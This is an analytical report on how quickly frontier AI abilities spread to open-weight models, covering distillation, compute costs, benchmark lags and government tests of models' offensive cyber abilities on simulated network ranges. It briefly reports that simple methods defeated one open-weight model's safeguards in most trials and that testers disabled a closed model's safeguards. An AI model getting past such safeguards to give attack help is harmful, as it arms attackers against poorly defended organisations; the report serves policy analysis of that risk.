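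Copying other people's methods is faster than inventing them. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, academics built RoseTTAFold, a near-equivalent that scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of o1's total, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But developers that copy still have to work out which methods matter and do their own training runs, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. The leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their work.

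Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising of these methods for a follower. It doesn't need an enormous amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude, from which MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

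The savings vary widely by subject, as DeepSeek's distilled models show. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. So a very small model can keep a narrow skill while losing much of the original's broader knowledge, which matters for safety because a malicious user may need only one skill.

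Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and developers still need large-scale trial-and-error training for the best reasoning. If distillation cuts compute needs by a factor of five, a thirtyfold compute gap becomes sixfold, and efficiency gains of 10× a year close the rest in about nine months. That is close to observed lags, but the 10× estimate may already include some gains from distillation, in which case this calculation counts them twice.

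Releasing weights makes a much bigger difference to everyone who isn't an AI developer. Someone with 32 H100s, about enough to run one copy of an advanced model, has a 625th of the compute of a 20,000-H100 cluster. To train an equivalent model themselves, they would have to wait 2.8 years if the compute needed fell 10× a year, or 5.9 years if it fell 3× a year. If any developer publishes such a model after nine months, the person with 32 H100s can download it that day, so their lag depends on the most capable developer willing to publish.

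Inference is getting cheaper too. Tadepalli cites price declines of 9× to 900× a year for a fixed level of benchmark performance. Hardware accounts for about 1.3× of this and better algorithms for about 3×. Much of the rest comes from changes in pricing and from developers who use extra compute in training so that a smaller model can perform as well. When such a developer publishes the weights, its large training budget directly lowers the cost for small users.

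All of this depends on decisions that a few companies can reverse. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Leading developers can also restrict access to their models, which makes distillation harder. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects them to do so because a developer can't easily recover its research costs if rivals distill each model within six months. He cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to only a few companies. Such restrictions would slow distillation but wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

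### Whether efficiency reduces spending

An Epoch AI essay argues that more efficient training increases demand for AI chips. Investment in AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while efficiency improved rapidly. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, many commentators predicted that demand would fall instead. If they were right, large computing sites would become less important as efficiency improved, and a regulator would have less to watch.

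One reason is the performance effect, as each dollar spent on a large training run buys a better model than before. Another is substitution, as businesses will shift spending to AI as it gets cheaper if it can replace other things they pay for, such as labor. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

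The history of computers is a better guide to the effects of falling costs than the often-cited Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption. The Epoch AI essay questions the Jevons analogy because efficiency usually reduces total use in modern energy markets. As the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined as a share after the dot-com crash.

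AI spending could follow the same path if models stop gaining valuable new abilities, because efficiency would then mostly make existing services cheaper. Distillation alone already works like this, since it mainly gives more people access to existing abilities. But if AI can do a large share of human work, spending has far more room to grow, because wages make up about 60% of the US economy and computing hardware about 0.6%. For now, spending is clearly rising, as the hyperscalers' capital expenditure shows.

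### The argument that cheap models will converge on the best

More spending doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leaders lose their edge when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will have a similar effect on AI more generally. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a small budget.

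They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Lower is better. With C as training compute in FLOP, their scaling formula is:

loss = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by 30%, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

Now compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader. If C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP, the difference in loss after t years is:

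gap = 1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × C₀)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ − (14ᵗ × C₀)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵]

The gap is largest when its rate of change is zero:

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

It peaks at about 0.20 and falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is spending about $340 million by then. The timing of the peak is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

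Convergence is faster for people who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that users with a fixed inference budget can run models nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times more training compute, so these users can soon run the best model available, if its owner lets them. The data in the paper support this claim about running models better than the one about training them. On one broad knowledge test, cheap commercial models came close to the best ones. But the gap between models of a fixed size, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for fixed training compute, and the best models looked constant or even seemed to be growing.

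The lag can grow even while the gap in loss shrinks. At the formula's growth rates, the $1,000 developer matches the leader's year-ten model in about year 19. The lag has grown to more than nine years, while the loss gap has fallen by more than half from its peak. The lag is more useful to a government that wants to know when a particular ability will spread.

### When small differences matter

Small differences in loss can also mean large differences in what a model can do, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns arithmetic may barely improve its average loss. Their formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from their own data.

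Long tasks show the problem clearly. Suppose a task consists of n steps, all of which have to succeed, and a model makes an error on a fraction ε of steps. The longest task it completes half the time has:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

If errors are independent, a model with a 1% error rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. The better model can therefore do tasks ten times as long, even though the two models' scores on a test of single steps, 99% and 99.9%, look like convergence.

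*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, generalizes this example. If a measure has an upper limit, as a success rate does, a developer with a fixed budget eventually gets arbitrarily close to the leader, as long as shared efficiency keeps improving. If it has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than log log C, for measures that behave regularly). Task length has no limit and grows fast enough for the gap to persist. Both kinds of measure can describe the same ability. A cheap phone can beat any human at chess, so extra compute no longer matters against humans, but it still helps one chess program beat another. Even on measures where developers eventually converge, the gap normally widens first and can take a long time to narrow.

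Leicht objects that catching up on old abilities doesn't make the newest ones affordable. Efficiency might make Mythos-level ability very cheap within a year, but it won't make Mythos's successor cheaper than Mythos, and frontier abilities have been getting more expensive for years. This is how the performance effect looks to customers, and it matters most to those who need the best model available, such as defenders whose attackers have a model nearly as good.

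Many dangers don't require the best model. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do such a task reliably, most of the harm is possible, and a better model elsewhere doesn't change that. Other dangers depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and how well the attack adapts to an active defender. A leader's extra compute can remain valuable against these dangers if the leader or its customers use it for defense.

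## How soon can anyone run what was recently the frontier?

Access to frontier-level AI spreads with three different lags. The download lag ends when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, whatever machine it needs. The gaming-card lag ends when such a model fits on one gaming graphics card. The training lag ends when a modest group could train an equal model from scratch. A common guess, that anyone can run the frontier's abilities on cheap hardware a year or two later, mixes up these lags.

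Once the download lag has passed, the original developer no longer decides who can use the capability, but users still need a server to run it. Once the gaming-card lag has passed, the necessary hardware is too common to track. The training lag is the delay that would remain if developers stopped publishing weights.

### The download lag

Epoch AI measures the download lag with its Capabilities Index, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 points. It found that the best open-weight models were an average of three months, or about 7 points, behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to late May 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points. Four months seems surprisingly short, because 8 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

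Part of the explanation is a lenient rule. For each day, the analysts take the best open-weight model and find the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. They resample the benchmark scores many times, recalculate the index each time, and count the open-weight model as matching the frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the trials. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag is six months.

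Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on January 27, 2026, illustrates how much the counting rule matters. It scored 148.2, just above OpenAI's o3 at 147.3 but below GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5.

| Where the count starts | Date | Kimi K2.5's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o3, which it narrowly beat | April 16, 2025 | 9.4 months |
| Release of GPT-5, the first closed model with a higher score | August 7, 2025 | 5.7 months |
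| Release of Gemini 3 Pro, if the margin of error makes Kimi K2.5 level with GPT-5 | November 18, 2025 | 2.3 months |

The longest figure is the most useful for a government that wants to know how long a new ability will remain exclusive to its developer. The other two measure how long ago frontier models surpassed the open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures based on a different index, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the date a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score.

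On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

These lags grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Raschka's figures also imply that it outscored the original Claude Fable 5 within about five months of that model's release in June. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models took more than nine months to overtake o3.

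*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that open-weight models are catching up faster than before. It divides the history of language models into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

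They conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are not much evidence for a regular pattern, and the result depends on which model is taken as the start of each era.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks, from around May 2026, suggests the opposite. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, rather than combining the scores. It then measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. About 110 such measurements give a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. The lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since.

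### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests can double a model's measured lag. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, which is also the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests by building training exercises that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark. This raises the score more than it raises general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-weight developers do it more, or filter known questions out of their training data less carefully. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on their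 benchmarks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are similarly mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (57.9%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%), and less than a point behind the best closed model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). But it ranked only 13th in Agent Arena, which estimates how well models do from what happens in users' real sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. Both results appear in a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

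Private benchmarks can be misleading too, by making the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies that promise not to store data, instead of the developer's own service. Those companies sometimes serve a slightly broken version of the model, which lowers its score. Two private benchmarks may also favor closed models. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and testers have exposed ARC-AGI's questions by running closed models on them through the developers' services. These problems could explain some of the difference between public and private benchmarks, but probably not all of it, since users also rate open-weight models below their benchmark scores.

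A model can match what the frontier reached only months earlier and still be well behind the current best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. By then, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

All these measures also leave out models that a company is using but hasn't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues consider it possible that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If so, and if Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had that capability for almost nine months, rather than five, before an open-weight model overtook it.

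The download lag is therefore shorter than "a year or two". A fair estimate is three to six months for scores on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months is safer for unfamiliar tasks. Some narrower tests show a lag between those ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven for cyber abilities.

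### The memory a model needs

The machine has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. The space they take depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits the user keeps for each:

memory for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers traditionally store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 40 billion parameters takes 20 GB and fits on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB and needs a server with several data-center chips.

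The leading open-weight models are mostly of the second kind. The table shows three of them, along with two models that fit on a gaming card. Most of the sizes come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and the last two columns are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 GB | one 24 GB gaming card |
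| Recursive's coding model | 39.8 billion | 2.5 billion | 20 GB | one 32 GB gaming card |
| Mistral's largest model | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 500 GB | eight H100s (640 GB) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | eight AMD MI355X chips (2,470 GB) |

Four of the five models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They consist of many sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them at a time. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

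AMD (2026) worked out what it takes to run Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro. Its published weights take 1.56 TB, somewhat more than the formula gives, because some of them stay at 16 bits. The weights are spread over eight MI355X chips and take up 191 GiB of each chip's 288 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The working memory for a text of a million tokens adds 14 GiB per chip, leaving about 83 GiB for other overheads. AMD ran 1,319 school math problems to check that the model worked, but published no speed figures.

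### The price of a server

Renting is the cheapest way to start. In mid-October 2026, H100s were advertised at $3.53 an hour but actually rented for $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nvidia's newer B300, which has as much memory as AMD's chip, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The other two prices in the table are the lowest offers in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*. Such offers may come with conditions, such as the provider's right to interrupt the customer's work.

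| Machine | Largest model from the table above | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | Recursive's coding model | $0.14 | $100 |
| Eight H100s | Mistral's largest model | $22 | $16,000 |
| Eight MI355X chips | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $36 | $26,000 |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $87 | $62,000 |

Prices vary widely. GPUTable also lists a B300 for $3.51 an hour, less than a third of the market figure.

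Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, or $26 per watt. A server with eight of the newest chips draws perhaps 14 kilowatts, so at that rate it would cost roughly $360,000 to buy. That is about six months' rent at the B300 price or 14 months' at the MI355X price.

These are the costs of running one copy for private use. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3 to many customers, according to the cloud company Northflank.

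The best open-weight models therefore don't run on "cheap hardware" if that means something people have at home. But a criminal group or a small company could easily afford the $6,000 to $15,000 it takes to rent a server for a week. The server draws fourteen kilowatts, about as much as eleven American households, and its eight chips are far below the 100,000 H100s that the 2023 order would have made reportable. A cloud company could still check who is renting the server, but buying one avoids that check.

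### The gaming-card lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For each of four measures, it fitted one trend line to the best small open-weight models and another to the frontier, and took the average distance between them.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
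| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag was longest where people judged the answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that the lag in real use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. But the lag in users' votes was shrinking, since small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

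The analysts also calculated how large a model the card could hold. They set aside about 7 GB for the text being processed and 2 GB for software, which left 23 GB of the card's 32 GB. At 0.54 bytes (slightly more than 4 bits) per parameter, that is enough for about 40 billion parameters. The text allowance covered only 8,000 tokens, while reasoning models often wrote 20,000. Allowing for 20,000 tokens would have lowered the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

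Newer designs have largely removed this problem. Qwen3.8-27B needs only 64 KiB of memory per token, according to Raschka, so 20,000 tokens take 1.3 GB. At that rate, a 32 GB card could hold the whole model and a text of about 230,000 tokens.

Epoch AI had not updated its gaming-card estimate by the end of October 2026, so the figure of 6 to 12 months dates from 2025. Its May 2026 scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in late February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. The first closed model with a higher score was probably o3, released ten months earlier. The hosted version may differ from the downloadable one, and rounding the weights to 4 bits would reduce quality somewhat.

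The models that a laptop can run have improved quickly too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. GLM-5.2 scored only a few points higher a month later. But the laptop has four times as much memory as the gaming card, and the May 2026 model fits only if users compress much of it to about 2 bits per parameter.

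One forecast implies a much longer lag for the card itself. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects an RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, so an ability would take about 21 months to get from the frontier to a gaming card.

"A year or two" is therefore about right for the lag between the frontier and models that run on a gaming card, which is cheap hardware, although the lag on benchmarks is slightly shorter. A year is a reasonable central estimate, with less for narrow skills that a small model can keep and up to two years for long, complicated tasks.

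### The training lag

Nobody seems to have measured the training lag directly, but Epoch AI gives training compute for some of the models it scores. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and slightly outscored o3 nine months after its release. It also outscored xAI's Grok 4, which had come out in July 2025 and may have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times as much. (Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative.)

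At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the training run for Kimi K2.5 would need:

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 4 million H100-hours

At $2.74 an hour, that is about $11 million. A thousand H100s would take 168 days. So nine months after o3 came out, a well-funded start-up with Moonshot's skills and data could have paid for a final training run at that level. Experiments and salaries would have cost extra.

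A university department or a small company might have $1 million for compute, so the cost of the same run would have to fall by a factor of 11 before either could afford it. That takes another year if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, or 2.2 years if it falls threefold. Counted from o3's release, the lag is 1.8 to 3 years, or 2.3 to 4 years if experiments triple the cost.

Even that may be optimistic. Small developers benefit less from efficiency gains that work best at large scale, and Moonshot may have saved compute by distilling Anthropic's models, as Anthropic alleges. A group without a stronger model to distill would need more compute or more time.

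Moonshot's newer models probably cost more to train. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, its 104 billion active parameters would have required:

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times as much as Kimi K2.5 and would cost $36 million at the same rental price. It is still less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 order.

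Two to four years is a more realistic estimate than one or two for a modest group to match a frontier model's general ability by training from scratch, and the hardware isn't cheap. A narrow specialized model could take much less time. But a group rarely has to start from scratch. Nous Research made its own version of Qwen3.8-27B by training the published model further, and the hosting company Fireworks did the same with Kimi K3. A small group that does this needs training compute only for the changes it wants.

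## How much offensive cyber capability is in downloadable models?

US officials designed the cloud customer checks to stop malicious cyber activity, so hacking is a natural first test of the claim that dangerous capability needs a lot of computing power. By December 2026, the best downloadable model could attack a simulated company network about as well as a closed model from June. The downloadable model can run on one server.

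### Fixed-level and relative risks

A fixed-level risk is a danger that arises once models reach a certain level of ability, even if they aren't the best available. For example, if a model can break into the network of a small clinic with old software and no security staff, a stronger model elsewhere makes no difference unless somebody uses it to protect the clinic.

A relative risk depends on how far the attacker is ahead of or behind the defender. A browser maker that searches its own code with the best available model will fix many flaws before attackers with older models find them. The protection is incomplete because fixes take time to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, could build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at around $1,000 each.

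Fixed-level risks depend mostly on how capable downloadable models are, and the lag behind frontier models only determines when they reach that capability. Relative risks depend on the lag and on how quickly defenders put their better models to use.

### The July 2026 measurements

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capability. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

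The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

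The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier itself.

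AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. The other, V4-Pro, trailed by more than seven months on the simulated network.

Other measurements from the first half of 2026 roughly agree. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also put GLM-5.2 at about the level of Opus 4.6. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a repost of a newsletter by Jack Clark, describes a separate study that compared models with human experts on offensive security tasks. The study found that GLM-5, an earlier model from Zhipu AI, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

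The open-weight models were also cheaper to use, at the developers' advertised prices:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a range | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One 100-million-token run on a range | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

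An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but much less if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI couldn't tell from the runs whether models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

### How large the spring jump was

The July study included the caveat that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it stood in February. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever observed. The study therefore couldn't show whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

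AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, measures the jump with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes with a given probability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes at 80% reliability. The best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to an estimate AISI made in February. At that rate, a model with a lag of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks between 1/1.8 and 1/2.8 as long as the frontier's:

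2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, but it isn't clear by how much, because the tests were too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It also finished one range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

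Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating when it promoted Mythos Preview as unusually dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack), which the debate often mixed up. An attacker generally needs both, but if the weakness is already known, they only need the exploit.

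The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploit development. The reviewers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly test this ability, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some early comparisons had found the two models equally capable, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks.

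The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. After Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries, though this is only partial evidence because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already checked.

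Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, who can do a lot of useful searching with cheap, easily available models. Exploit development improved most, which is less encouraging because many organizations are slow to fix flaws that are already public. A model that builds good exploits is a fixed-level risk for those organizations.

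### How open-weight models caught up

In July, US and UK government testers jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first open-weight model after that month's study. It was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so these averages understate how far behind Kimi K3 was.

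The difference was even clearer in exploit development. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws in the ExploitBench benchmark, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive work, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little of it. If distillation fully explained the gap, filters on closed models would also slow the spread of cyber ability into open-weight ones. The autumn's results cast doubt on this and suggest that any delay would be months at most.

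In September, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but much stronger cyber abilities. Zhipu AI's own description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training. The company says GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks, and that cyber ability developed faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, and benefits if customers consider open-weight models unsafe. However, they also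 cite an assessment by CAISI, which has no such interest and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, but that doesn't make the two equally capable. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber index to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 was out by September 17, when CAISI published its assessment. If the gap is counted from the model's release, the closed frontier was at GLM-5.3's level by mid-March at the latest, a few weeks before Mythos Preview.

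### The December test

An open-weight model reached the level of the Mythos family soon afterwards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, compares Moonshot's newest model with Mythos 5, the closed frontier of June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview and only modestly better at exploit development. The testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released.

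The detailed results below come from Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | a small company network that follows baseline security guidance; the model starts inside | finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | finished 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 of 23 |
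| Doing Life Advanced | a similar network with up-to-date machines; the model starts outside | finished 1 of 10 attempts | finished none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
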